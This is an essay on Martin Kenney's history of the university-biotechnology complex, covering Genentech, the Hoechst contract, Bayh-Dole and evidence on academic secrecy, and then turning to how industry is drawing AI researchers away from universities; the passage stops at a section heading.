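# Martin Kenney's "Biotechnology: The University-Industrial Complex" as a precedent for industry-dominated AI research

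## Kenney's account of how molecular biology became a business

*Biotechnology: The University-Industrial Complex* is a 1986 book by the American social scientist Martin Kenney about the early biotechnology industry in the United States. It describes how molecular biology professors, investors, and large chemical and drug companies turned a university science into a business within about ten years. Kenney uses "university-industrial complex" to mean the contracts, shareholdings and shared staff that joined universities to biotechnology companies, and the book argues that these ties undermined the university's educational role. Molecular biology is an earlier case of a science that moved quickly from the campus to the market, which makes it relevant to artificial intelligence, where companies now employ many of the leading researchers and own most of the computing power.

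Kenney's book grew out of his doctoral dissertation at Cornell. He worked in a department of agricultural economics and rural sociology at Ohio State University, which helps to explain why one of the book's ten chapters deals with farming. Sheldon Krimsky, reviewing the book for *American Scientist*, listed its sources as reports from the financial community, contracts between universities and companies, trade journals, company prospectuses and personal interviews. The book first covers DNA and the long research contracts, then professors as entrepreneurs and the venture capital startups, and then the multinationals. In the 1990s Kenney returned to the subject in a chapter, *Biotechnology and the Creation of a New Economic Space*, which reuses several of the book's figures.

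### A technique that companies did not have

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources in a laboratory. In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and to put the plasmid into a living bacterium. When the bacterium divides, it copies the new gene along with its own, and it can make the protein the gene codes for. A tank of bacteria could therefore produce human insulin, at a time when drug companies were extracting insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle.

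Almost everyone who could do this worked in a university or a public research institute. Drug companies had traditionally drawn on academic science by hiring graduates and paying professors for advice. In electronics, Kenney points out, industrial laboratories had made many of the central advances, but in molecular biology the techniques, and even the target products, came from university laboratories. The drug companies had little expertise of their own in recombinant DNA and at first regarded it only as a research tool. Kenney adds that the public quarrel of the mid-1970s over the technique's safety drew investors' attention and may also have discouraged the established firms from moving in.

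Universities had reasons to look for new money. Johnson's (1981) *Biotechnology*, a briefing paper for Congress that the Congressional Research Service updated in July 1982, reports that in the mid-1950s the federal government supplied about 55 percent of university research funding and industry 8 percent. By the late 1960s the federal share had passed 70 percent and industry's had dropped below 3. This reliance on federal money left universities exposed when enrolments shrank and federal support declined. Federal funding also required paperwork, and by one estimate Harvard's faculty spent 80,000 hours on federal forms in 1975 alone.

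Scholars disagree about how much this squeeze explains. Davies, in *Biotechnology Industry's Movers and Shakers*, a review of the book, reads Kenney as arguing that two pressures worked together, the need to find support for research and the discovery that molecular biology could make money. Powell and Owen-Smith (1998), in *Universities and the Market for Intellectual Property in the Life Sciences*, attribute the change almost entirely to the second. They argue that changed incentives, rather than an urgent shortage of funds, pushed universities towards commerce. The chronology gives their view some support, since investors were already approaching laboratories in 1976.

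### Genentech and the professors' companies

Venture capitalists collect money from institutions and wealthy people, buy shares in risky young firms, and profit when they sell those shares to the public or to a larger company. In *Venture Capital Financed Innovation and Technological Change in the US*, Florida and Kenney describe how venture capitalists also help set up firms and build networks that include universities, banks and large companies. By the mid-1970s they had made fortunes in electronics around Boston and San Francisco, close to the leading laboratories in molecular biology, and they were used to backing unproven technology. Kenney considers these investors crucial. Europe and Japan had no such community, and the new biology there went into existing chemical and drug companies, with few new firms.

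Genentech set the pattern for biotechnology companies, although Cetus, founded in 1971, came before it. Kenney writes that Robert Swanson, formerly of the venture partnership Kleiner Perkins, and Herbert Boyer, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, founded Genentech in January 1976. Kleiner Perkins invested the first $100,000 and housed the company in its own offices. For the next two years, Genentech ran its experiments in Boyer's university laboratory, first to clone the human gene for somatostatin, a small hormone, and then to clone the gene for insulin. Its first employees included postdoctoral researchers from that laboratory, who began to work only on company projects.

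In 1978 Genentech announced that it had cloned the insulin gene, and Eli Lilly, the largest American producer of insulin, paid for a licence on the bacterium. Two years later Genentech sold shares to the public at $35 each. The price passed $80 on the first day, then fell back to about where it had started. Genentech was spending more than it earned and had no product on the market, so the sale showed that investors could make money from a biotechnology firm long before it had anything to sell.

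Imitators followed quickly. By the count in Kenney's book, 19 biotechnology firms started up between 1971 and 1978, then nine in 1979, 18 in 1980 and 33 in 1981. The number dropped to 11 in 1982 and four in 1983. Kenney blames the stock market more than the science, because during the recession venture capitalists could not sell their shares and had to keep supporting the loss-making firms they already owned. Culliton, who covered the new ties between universities and industry for *Science* in 1982, put the number of small, scientist-founded companies at nearly 200, and must have used a looser definition.

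These firms needed scientists, and the only large supply was in universities. Postdoctoral researchers were easy to hire, but professors with tenure and good salaries were not, and the best of them often refused to leave at any price. So the startups invented the scientific advisory board, a panel of well-known professors who stayed in their university posts, advised the firm, helped it recruit and kept it informed about new academic work. The firms paid them in shares, and several became multimillionaires when their companies went public.

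Dual affiliation, holding a university post and a company role at the same time, thus became ordinary in the field. In 1982 Boyer was a director and vice president of Genentech and still on the San Francisco faculty. Walter Gilbert and Mark Ptashne, members of the same Harvard department, were part owners of competing companies. That year, Philip Hilts wrote in the *Washington Post* that virtually all the top university researchers in genetic engineering had become paid consultants to companies. A few researchers did have to choose between the two roles. Johnson records that Gilbert decided to resign from Harvard in July 1982 to keep a position at Biogen, which he had helped found.

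### Hoechst buys into a hospital

The large companies had ignored the technique and now had to catch up. Kenney describes three routes, which they usually took all at once. They built up their own laboratories, made deals with the startups, and signed long sponsored research contracts, under which a company pays for university research and receives rights in return. Building up their own laboratories was slow because good molecular biologists did not want to work in company laboratories that were far from the leading universities and behind them in the science.

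The best-known contract was between Massachusetts General Hospital, a teaching hospital affiliated with Harvard, and Hoechst, a West German chemical and drug company. The two sides announced it in May 1981. The hospital's executive summary, *Agreement Between MGH and Hoechst A.G. Concerning Financial Support*, sets out the terms. Hoechst would pay for an entire new department of molecular biology for about ten years. The agreement would then renew for five years at a time unless someone ended it. The department would start with about 50 people and grow to about 100 when it moved into a new research building, planned for September 1983. The hospital would appoint all the staff under its ordinary rules.

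In exchange, Hoechst received the right to a licence under any patent from research it had sponsored "in whole or in part". The parties would negotiate royalties case by case, according to how much Hoechst had contributed. Hoechst could also send up to four of its people to work and train in the department, and representatives to a yearly symposium. Three of its senior managers would sit with three hospital trustees on a committee that oversaw the agreement.

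Other terms protected the scientists. Hoechst could choose which projects to fund but could not direct them, and the department could take a rejected project to another funder. Researchers could publish everything if they first gave the hospital its customary notice, and they could collaborate with anyone, subject to the hospital's normal policies. On paper, Hoechst bought early access and a claim on results, and left the choice of research questions to the department. But a sponsor that can refuse any project still influences what gets done, particularly when it is paying for the whole department.

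Accounts differ on how strong the licensing right was. Johnson describes a first option on licences. Herbert Morton, in an article for the research institute Resources for the Future, wrote that the agreement provided for exclusive licences. The hospital's summary refers only to "a license". The licensing right mattered politically because federal grants had paid for much of the science Hoechst was building on. Representative Albert Gore, who chaired a House subcommittee on the subject, asked whether industry was "skimming off the cream" of decades of public spending. At the subcommittee's request, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined the contract. It concluded that the hospital should be able to keep Hoechst's research separate from federal research, but that trouble could arise whenever it was unclear whether Hoechst alone had paid for the work behind a patent.

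Accounts also differ on the price. Johnson gives $50 million, while Culliton, Kirkus Reviews in its notice of Kenney's book, and Kenney in the later chapter give $70 million. The hospital's summary probably explains the gap. Its figure of about $50 million covers only operating funds. Hoechst also agreed to pay for renovating and equipping existing space, and for constructing and equipping the department's part of the new building, but the summary gives no amount for either. The $70 million would then be the total, though none of these accounts itemises it. Pierce (1981), in *Research Bill May Help MGH Grant*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper, gave a figure of $60 million, which also fits this reading, and said the grant was conditional on the hospital's finishing the laboratory by the following April.

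### Other contracts, and how much money there was

Other chemical companies made similar deals with Harvard before and after Hoechst's. In 1974 Harvard signed a 12-year agreement with Monsanto, worth $23 million in research support, laboratory space and endowment, and gave Monsanto the patent rights to a substance that may help tumours to grow. A month after the Hoechst announcement, Du Pont promised Harvard Medical School $6 million for genetics research, on condition, according to The Christian Science Monitor, that it got exclusive licences to market any products.

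In June 1982 Monsanto agreed to pay Washington University in St. Louis $23.5 million over five years. In earlier deals between companies and universities, one or two star professors had controlled the money. The two sides had learned from those deals, and they agreed that a committee of four scientists from the company and four from the university would choose among applications from the medical faculty. The university would hold the patents, and Morton reports that Monsanto would have an exclusive licence on discoveries it alone had financed. Monsanto would see manuscripts before publication and could delay them for about 30 days, or longer in some cases, while it filed for a patent. Howard Schneiderman, a senior vice president at Monsanto, told Culliton that the company expected to get more from the university than from spending the same money in its own laboratories. The money also paid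 for Monsanto's scientists to learn from the university, and dozens of them might be working on campus at any one time.

These sums were small beside public funding, though they looked enormous to biologists. Edward David, president of Exxon Research and Engineering, estimated in 1982 that industry was spending about $200 million a year on academic research in all fields nationwide. That was about 4 percent of what the federal government spent. Hoechst's operating money came to roughly $5 million a year, while the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, was more than $3.5 billion.

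Industry funding was uneven across fields, so the national average of 4 percent badly understates corporate influence in molecular biology. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet, summarising a survey of companies that *Science* published, reported that industry spent nearly $121 million on university research in biotechnology in 1984 and supplied between 16 and 24 percent of the funding for such research.

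### Universities rewrite their rules

Kenney stresses that molecular biology could not have gone far as a business unless somebody could own the results. Private investors will not pay for work whose product they cannot sell, so the pioneers of a new industry have to help create the property rules as well as the product. In 1975 César Milstein and Georges Köhler invented a way of making monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies that all bind to one target, and did not patent it. By 1980 Milstein was filing for a patent on a particular antibody. Stanford had asked the National Institutes of Health in 1974 whether it could patent the basic method of recombinant DNA, which Boyer had developed with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. The institutes eventually agreed that universities could patent and license such work.

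Congress extended the permission to universities generally with the Bayh-Dole Act, which became law in December 1980 and took effect the following July. The act let universities own and license inventions made with federal money, so they could offer a sponsor future licences even where public grants had paid for part of the research. Genentech, the Lilly licence and the first Monsanto contract all came before the act, so it did not start the process Kenney describes. But it removed a doubt that would have affected every later deal, and it encouraged patenting at universities that had never done much of it. Powell and Owen-Smith report that 28 universities received 96 patents in 1965, and that about 150 received nearly 1,500 in 1992.

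Owning shares in companies was a harder issue than owning patents. In October 1980 Harvard's president, Derek Bok, asked the faculty to consider a plan for the university to own 10 percent of a new biotechnology company, alongside a Harvard professor and outside investors, and to let the company use Harvard's patents. Professors, newspapers and other universities attacked the idea, and Bok dropped it within six weeks. At the University of California, Davis, the plant geneticist Raymond Valentine helped to negotiate a $2.5 million grant from Allied Chemical while setting up a company, Calgene. Soon after the talks ended, Allied bought 20 percent of Calgene, and Valentine had to withdraw from the grant.

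Cases like these led universities to reconsider their rules. A Harvard faculty council proposed that professors disclose outside commitments and limit them to a fifth of their time. Yale went further in a statement that *Science* printed in December 1982. It proposed that professors who managed a company built on their own research, or held enough shares to influence it, might have to take a limited unpaid leave, perhaps a year, and then give up either the company or their tenure.

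The most prominent attempt at common rules took place in March 1982 at Pajaro Dunes, on the California coast. Donald Kennedy, the president of Stanford, invited the heads of Harvard, MIT, Caltech and the University of California, along with faculty members and executives from 11 corporations, including Du Pont, Eli Lilly and Genentech. The meeting was closed, and critics of the rush to commercialise could not attend. After two days the participants issued a statement that they called an agenda, not a policy. They agreed that sponsored research should stay open apart from brief delays for patents, and that each university needed some way to reassure the public about its contracts, perhaps by publishing the relevant clauses. They advised universities against investing in their own professors' companies without strong safeguards. They recorded that they disagreed about whether a sponsor should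 get exclusive rights to everything it paid for, a question the Hoechst and Du Pont contracts had raised. Al Meyerhoff, who led a coalition of labour, environmental and consumer groups, called much of the document "window dressing".

### The small firms come to depend on the large

The last step in Kenney's account is the startups' ties to multinationals. A small firm could clone a gene and develop a product from it, but clinical trials, Food and Drug Administration approval and sales to doctors required far more money and staff, which the multinationals had. Kenney found that nearly all startups had at least one contract with a multinational. Hybritech, one of the more successful antibody companies, sold itself to Eli Lilly in 1985. Genentech, one of the two most successful startups, later sold 60 percent of its stock to the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche.

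Culliton reported in 1982 that observers expected the large companies to buy up or drive out some of the small ones, and expected the frantic dealmaking on campus to calm down once industry had caught up. Both predictions came partly true. The big university contracts tapered off in the late 1980s, but universities patented and licensed more each year. The multinationals never absorbed enough of the science to do without the universities or the startups, and new firms kept appearing. By 1994 the United States had nearly 700 of them.

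## Does corporate money damage university science? Kenney's charge, the replies and later evidence

Kenney thought universities were giving up the qualities that had made the new industry possible. In *The Ethical Dilemmas of University-Industry Collaborations* (1987), which takes many of its arguments from the book, he judges the new ties between universities and industry by four norms of pure science that the sociologist Robert Merton set out in 1942. Universalism means judging a claim on its merits, whoever makes it. Communism, in Merton's sense, means that findings belong to all scientists, so researchers must share them. Disinterestedness means putting the truth ahead of private gain, and organised scepticism means testing every claim before accepting it. In 1952 James Conant, a chemist and then president of Harvard, described similar values that set the scientific community apart from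 industry.

Kenney admits that secrecy, greed and jealousy exist in universities, but he claims that most university scientists largely follow the norms and, more importantly, that everyone expects them to.

### One person, two sets of duties

Kenney's argument rests on the different rules of business and the university, and does not require business to be wicked. A manager who tricks a competitor into pursuing the wrong line of research is considered smart, but a professor who did the same would disgrace the profession. Listeners expect an industry employee who testifies to Congress to give the industry's view, but they expect a professor to be unbiased. The public pays for that impartiality through grants, student loans and tax exemptions. A professor who is also affiliated with a company is bound by both sets of rules, and Kenney doubted that anyone could honour both.

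Kenney had little objection to ordinary consulting. Earlier consultants had usually worked with several companies, whereas shares tied a professor to the success of a single company. In July 1985 Ivor Royston of the University of California, San Diego, held Hybritech shares worth $10 million. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, held shares worth about $1.2 million in the firm Collaborative Research, and said his safeguard against conflicts of interest was a pledge to avoid them.

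Kenney expected four kinds of damage. The first was secrecy, since scientists at conferences were already refusing to answer questions for commercial reasons. Research would also shift towards quick payoffs, because young scientists would learn that basic research did not pay. Students would suffer if a busy professor neglected them, steered them into topics useful to the company, or passed their unpublished results to it. Finally, the public would lose its disinterested experts. Kenney quotes the Harvard professor Otto Solbrig, who feared that people would see the university as an interested party in debates about new technology.

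Kenney did not expect universities to stop this on their own, because they were competing for the same sponsors. All of them would be better off with strict terms, but each could win a contract by offering looser ones. The statements from Pajaro Dunes and a later meeting in Philadelphia called for vigilance without criticising any existing activity. Kenney argued that industry would eventually lose too, because its future products depended on the basic research it was encouraging scientists to abandon.

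This is a strong argument about incentives, but Kenney offers little evidence of how often the harms occurred. He says he chose the cases to pose the problems starkly, and much of his other evidence comes from press reports and congressional testimony. He overstates when he writes that Hoechst had bought "near total control" of a department, since the terms the hospital published let scientists take a rejected project to another funder.

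### The replies

The first reviewers mostly accepted Kenney's diagnosis. Kirkus Reviews called the book a measured appraisal and repeated its warning that sponsors could steer research towards near-term returns. Davies thought that Kenney described the conflicts of interest accurately. Publishers Weekly noted that the book ends with a broader worry about whether investors seeking a return should control the power to change forms of life. Yale University Press, which published the book, selected extracts from other reviews, all favourable. In one, Krimsky praises Kenney's "valuable conjectures", a fair description because the harms were still conjectural in 1986.

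People involved in the new arrangements were less worried. *University/Industry Relationships* (1984), a chapter of an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, describes interviews with administrators, professors and graduate students at six leading universities and with representatives of 15 companies. Nearly 85 percent of those who answered thought the ties had not affected how university scientists did research. About as many saw no substantial effect on collaboration. Slightly more than half saw no change in the quality of education, and the others thought any effect had been good. The office acknowledged that the sample was not representative, and many of the interviewees had a stake in the deals. Some interviewees suspected that relations were good only because there were almost no products yet, and so no revenue to fight over.

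Defenders also pointed out that industry supplied only a small share of the money. *University-Industry Relations*, a chapter in a National Academy Press book of the mid-1980s, puts that share at 3 to 4 percent of university research funding. It argues that agriculture, chemistry and engineering had already solved similar problems. Its main example is Monsanto's contract with Washington University. The two sides kept Monsanto's money below 10 percent of the medical school's research budget, barred individual scientists from profiting from the results, and arranged for outside scientists to review the programme every three years. Thirty-eight investigators in 12 of the school's 19 departments were receiving grants. David Kipnis of the medical school said that the 30-day patent review had not hindered publication.

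The Washington University contract is a better answer to Kenney than the national percentage. As the previous section noted, industry's share was several times higher in biotechnology than nationally, and funding figures leave out professors' shareholdings. Washington University removed much of what Kenney objected to by taking away the chance of private profit, and it still got the money. However, Kipnis was speaking for one of the parties to the contract, and few universities copied all of its safeguards.

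Private research laboratories objected that universities, backed by public money, were moving into applied work that businesses could do. This supports Kenney's view that universities and companies were growing alike, though the laboratories were worried about harm to business rather than to universities.

The historian Steven Shapin made a more basic objection in *The Scientific Life* (2008). He argued that science was never free of commerce, and that writers such as Merton had contrasted universities with industry without looking closely at industrial laboratories. Many of those laboratories let their scientists publish and gave them considerable freedom, while university scientists had heavy teaching loads and funders to please. If Shapin is right, Kenney was wrong to compare biotechnology with an earlier university science free of commercial influence, because there was no such period.

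Kenney's own article gives Shapin some support. MIT's Research Laboratory of Applied Chemistry did $172,000 of contract research in 1927, and companies were already suppressing university results around then. Kenney could answer that a norm restrains people even when they sometimes break it, and that owning part of a company is a stronger temptation than a consulting fee. Shapin's objection weakens the claim that university science was pure until companies corrupted it. But scientists with company money might still behave differently from those without it, and surveys can test that.

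### Secrecy

David Blumenthal, a physician and health policy researcher at Harvard, led most of the surveys. For *Industrial support of university research in biotechnology* (1986), Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues asked companies what they gained from funding university research. The figures here are from Pink Sheet. Based on answers from 106 companies, the researchers estimated that 46 percent of all biotechnology firms funded university research. Among firms with such ties, 41 percent had obtained at least one trade secret from the work they paid for. A trade secret is valuable knowledge that its owner keeps from competitors, so it directly contradicts Merton's norm of sharing. The companies also got more patent applications per dollar from universities than from their other research, which gave them good reason to continue.

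The same group then surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 major American universities. *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues, 1986) found that biotechnology researchers with industry funding were much more likely than those without it to report that their work had led to trade secrets.

Kenney also reports that from about 1984 laboratories began requiring anyone who wanted to borrow biological material to sign a form. Genentech's form let the borrower publish only with the company's consent, which it promised not to withhold unreasonably. Harvard asked borrowers to keep in touch and report on their work. Milstein's laboratory in Cambridge, England, instead used its form to ask that nobody patent the products.

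A survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, published by Blumenthal's group in 1997, found that 20 percent had held back a publication for more than six months. According to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, 28 percent of those scientists had done so to slow the spread of results they did not want. This group, just under 6 percent of everyone surveyed, includes scientists who censored themselves as well as those under pressure from a sponsor. In the best-known case of such pressure, Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, from publishing evidence that its thyroid drug Synthroid worked no better than cheaper versions.

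Geneticists had trouble getting data even after publication. The Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002) describes a survey by Eric Campbell and colleagues, answered by 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for data or materials behind a published finding, 47 percent had been refused at least once in three years. In a later analysis, apparently of the same respondents, Blumenthal and colleagues found that 44 percent of geneticists and 32 percent of the others had withheld data themselves. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* adds that those who withheld data were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding, which fits Kenney's suspicion that personal stakes matter more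 than grants.

Secrecy is therefore the best supported of the harms Kenney alleged. In a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Harvard group reports that scientists with industry funding were significantly more likely to delay publication for over six months so that the result could be commercialised. After surveying companies in the mid-1990s, Blumenthal and colleagues concluded that ties between universities and industry might threaten openness more than universities generally acknowledged. The surveys do not show how much of this secrecy was due to industry. Scientists also hide work from academic rivals, as the Office of Technology Assessment had noted, and the Harvard group began its surveys only after biotechnology had become a business.

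Universities could limit the problem with rules, but they were slow to write them. The Harvard group's review cites an analysis of conflict-of-interest policies at the 100 universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health in 1998. Only 12 percent of the policies set a specific limit on publication delays. Most American and Canadian research universities later adopted written policies on sponsored research, and these usually allow delays of less than six months.

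### Research topics and output

The evidence that industry money changed what scientists studied is weaker. In the 1986 faculty survey, researchers with industry funds were much more likely than those without to say that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. Blumenthal and colleagues warned that their data could not establish cause. Companies may fund researchers who already like practical problems.

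Kenney feared that commercial work would distract professors from science, yet those with industry support published more than their colleagues. The gap was still there a decade later. *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, the Harvard group's review in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that faculty with industry funding published an average of 14.6 articles in three years, compared with 10.1 for other faculty. But companies look for productive scientists, so these professors may have attracted funding because they already published more.

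Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction*, tried to deal with this problem by following 3,862 academic life scientists over time. They estimated how likely each scientist was to patent, given that person's record so far, and gave more weight to those whose behaviour was less likely, such as scientists who patented despite a record that made it improbable. The weighting makes patenters and non-patenters comparable on everything the researchers could observe. After this correction, patenting still raised the number of publications and had a weak positive effect on their quality. They also found signs that patenters were shifting towards questions of commercial interest.

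Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the common fear about academic patenting is "misplaced". That is sound for the quantity and quality of papers, where the evidence contradicts Kenney's pessimism, but it is less convincing as a general conclusion. The weights cannot correct for ambitions or opportunities that the data don't record, and a scientist can publish more while sharing less. Patents also differ from sponsors' contracts and shareholdings. Finally, the possible shift in research topics is the harm Kenney predicted.

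None of these studies measured the research that did not happen. If a whole field moves towards marketable questions, comparing patenters with non-patenters inside that field will miss the change, because both groups have moved. Kenney later softened his prediction that industry would destroy its own source of ideas. In the 1990s chapter he wrote that public science "continues to flourish" and to produce new discoveries for companies to use, though he still maintained that privatisation had constrained the flow of materials and information.

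### Students and independent experts

Blumenthal's group surveyed 693 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at six universities in 1985. Powledge's *Student-Faculty Ties Examined* reports that a little more than a third had industry support, either directly or through their professors, and that at least 12 percent of all respondents felt constrained in discussing their work. The Harvard group's later review reports that 34 percent of trainees with industry-supported advisers felt constrained. The two figures agree if the 34 percent covers everyone with industry support, since 34 percent of a little more than a third is about 12 percent. The review adds that these trainees published less than their peers, whereas professors with industry support published more than theirs. Even so, most respondents thought the benefits of industry money outweighed the risks.

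*Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a later survey of roughly 1,000 trainees, found that a third thought withholding had harmed their education. It described the problem as more pressing in the life sciences than in chemical engineering or computer science. Students clearly suffer some of the harm from secrecy, whatever causes it. But these surveys did not establish whether professors steered students into company topics or handed their results to a company, the two more serious abuses on Kenney's list. Two decades after the 1985 survey, the Harvard group concluded that there was little evidence for or against the claim that industry ties harm trainees.

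Research on expert bias is more plentiful, though most of it concerns drugs and clinical trials rather than the laboratory biology Kenney studied. The Harvard review cites a 2004 analysis that pooled 23 studies and found that industry sponsorship was associated with conclusions favourable to industry. Scientists may be bending their findings, but companies may also fund only the studies they expect to come out well, or ask different questions. Any of these would skew the published literature.

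Industry ties have also become so common that independent experts are harder to find. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* cites a 2007 survey of 3,080 academic life scientists, 53 percent of whom had some relationship with industry. Kenney predicted that the university's tarnished image would put public funding at risk. That did not happen in the following two decades, and Congress doubled the National Institutes of Health budget between 1998 and 2003.

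### Kenney turns to the university's patents

Kenney's later work puts more of the blame on universities. Economists and sociologists laid some of the groundwork by asking how discoveries had reached companies. In *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, Zucker, Darby and Brewer found that the presence of "star" scientists, the field's most productive researchers, strongly predicted where and when biotechnology firms started. After they controlled for these stars, areas with more venture capital firms had fewer foundings. This qualifies Kenney's emphasis on investors, although the study compares places within the United States, whereas Kenney's main evidence was that Europe and Japan had no such investors.

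Zucker and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call natural excludability. Others could not easily use the new techniques without the scientists who had mastered them, so those scientists could profit from what they knew. Technology moved quickly into companies without any special organisation to transfer it. This raises the question of why universities needed to own and license the results, though the study does not measure damage to universities.

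Kenney took up that question with Donald Patton in a 2009 article, which a reader summarizes in AcaWiki's *Reconsidering the Bayh-Dole Act and the Current University Invention Ownership Model*. Universities use technology licensing offices to sell the rights that the Bayh-Dole Act gave them. Kenney and Patton argue that these offices pursue revenue more than the spread of technology, know less than the inventor about who could use an invention, and are slowed down by university politics. Some offices charge for uses in research, which in effect taxes other scientists. Inventors often get around the office, for instance by arranging for the patent to originate in a company.

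The usual defence is that companies will not develop an invention unless they can license it. The most common example is the Cohen-Boyer patent on the basic method of recombinant DNA, which earned Stanford and the University of California $255 million. Kenney and Patton reply that laboratories and companies had been using the method since 1973, years before the patent, and that monoclonal antibodies spread just as fast with no patent on the basic technique.

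Kenney and Patton propose two alternatives. Universities could let inventors own their inventions and choose whether to use the licensing office. The other option is to put inventions in the public domain or license them to anyone who wants a license. This would do more for openness but is weakest for drugs, because a company may refuse to pay for trials if competitors can copy the product. Kenney and Patton think there are alternatives even for drugs.

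In their 2009 article, Kenney and Patton repeat the book's fear that commerce will remake the university, warning of research universities becoming a "hybrid of corporate contractor and small firm incubator". But the first proposal would give professors more freedom to do business, and in 1986 Kenney had treated professors' business activities as a central part of the problem. In 2011 Kenney and Patton compared six universities to see whether inventor ownership encourages startups, treating startups as desirable. Kenney did not withdraw his charge that private interests restrict the sharing of science, but by 2009 he counted the university among those interests.

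## The case that AI is repeating what happened in molecular biology

The comparison between AI and biotechnology is older than Kenney's book. In *Comparing Artificial Intelligence and Genetic Engineering*, Dickson (1984) wrote in *AI Magazine* that AI was moving rapidly from universities into the market, and that genetic engineering was one of the few similarly obscure academic subjects to have done so. Dickson summarised the commercial history of genetic engineering, compared the two fields, and drew lessons for AI companies. One similarity was that the public might distrust both fields, whose names carried a hint of "meddling in areas best left alone" (quoted in Hagemann, 2017, *The Parallel Fears Driving Perceptions of AI and Genomics*). Dickson's main lesson was that the future would be good but would not develop as people imagined.

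Dickson wanted to help the new AI industry, whereas Kenney, writing two years later, was worried about the university. Kaplan (1984), in the same magazine as Dickson, described how journalists, investors and entrepreneurs had joined a quiet community of researchers, and saw no way for the field to return to the ivory tower (*The Industrialization of Artificial Intelligence*).

The boom that Dickson and Kaplan were watching did not last. Companies had invested in expert systems, which give advice by applying rules to a store of facts. Work (2016) recounts in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* that nearly every major American corporation had an AI group in the 1980s, and that by the 1990s companies associated AI with hype and failure. Biotechnology also slumped in the early 1980s, but new firms kept appearing.

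The present case therefore rests on a second wave. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of that wave to 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto sold a startup to Google and joined the company with two graduate students. Like Genentech, the startup came out of a professor's laboratory, but it went straight to a large, established company.

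### Researchers leave the university

Akcigit and colleagues have the best data on the talent parallel, though they were studying the labour market rather than testing Kenney's argument. They matched published researchers to US Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers for two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. These figures are on the high side because they count every employer outside higher education as industry and include anyone who publishes mainly on AI, even if that means a single paper.

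Pay explains much of the movement to industry. The top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. Top academics' pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period, so the gap grew about fivefold. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reports high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries for new graduates. The companies can easily afford these salaries. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025.

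Biotechnology startups let professors stay at their universities and paid them in shares, because the best ones would not leave for any amount of money. AI companies have persuaded many professors to leave, so industry's pull on academics is stronger in AI than in the case Kenney described.

The people who leave are the ones universities would most like to keep. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move. Sanders and Schneier report in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* that a researcher about five years into a career, whose work was among the most cited, was 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. That figure comes from a model based on nearly seven million papers and compares two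 very different groups, so it is better evidence of whom companies want than of how many people leave.

Companies also rely on academic peer review to find these people. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes referees' scores even for rejected papers, so the economists could compare accepted and rejected authors whose papers had similar scores. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

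Zucker and colleagues had found that star scientists strongly predicted where biotechnology firms started. If the same is true of AI, a university that loses its stars should produce fewer firms. Gofman and Jin (2022), who cite that work in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded startups. Gofman and Jin also studied 504 graduates who had founded AI companies. Where departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher, the number of future founders was nearly 5 percent lower, and their startups raised about 20 percent less early funding.

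Gofman and Jin checked several other explanations. The best doctoral students had not started going elsewhere, judging by where winners of prestigious AI fellowships enrolled. Graduates of the same universities founded as many companies in other parts of information technology as before, so the universities probably had not declined in general. Departures in the three years before graduation made no significant difference, which suggests that departures hurt students who arrived too late to learn from the professor. The study is observational, and the drop in founders is modest. Gofman and Jin also treat startups as a benefit, which Kenney did not. But their preferred explanation, that students learn less when their professors go into business, is close to one of Kenney's fears.

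In the summer of 2016, Work interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers in universities and companies in the United States, Canada and Britain, and almost all said they were not worried about industry taking people from academia. Half mentioned that there were too few faculty posts anyway, and one compared academia to a Ponzi scheme. Most thought that hiring was cyclical and that many researchers would return when companies lost interest. One industry researcher did not expect them to return and did not mind, because chip manufacturing had also once been an academic field. Work found the interviewees through one another's recommendations and warns that they do not represent the field.

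The point about faculty posts is sound, because a university that had no job to offer a researcher does not lose a professor when that researcher goes to industry. The prediction of a cycle is less well supported. Akcigit and colleagues found that moves from academia to industry sped up from about 2017, and that young researchers joining large, old companies accounted for the rise.

### Two employers

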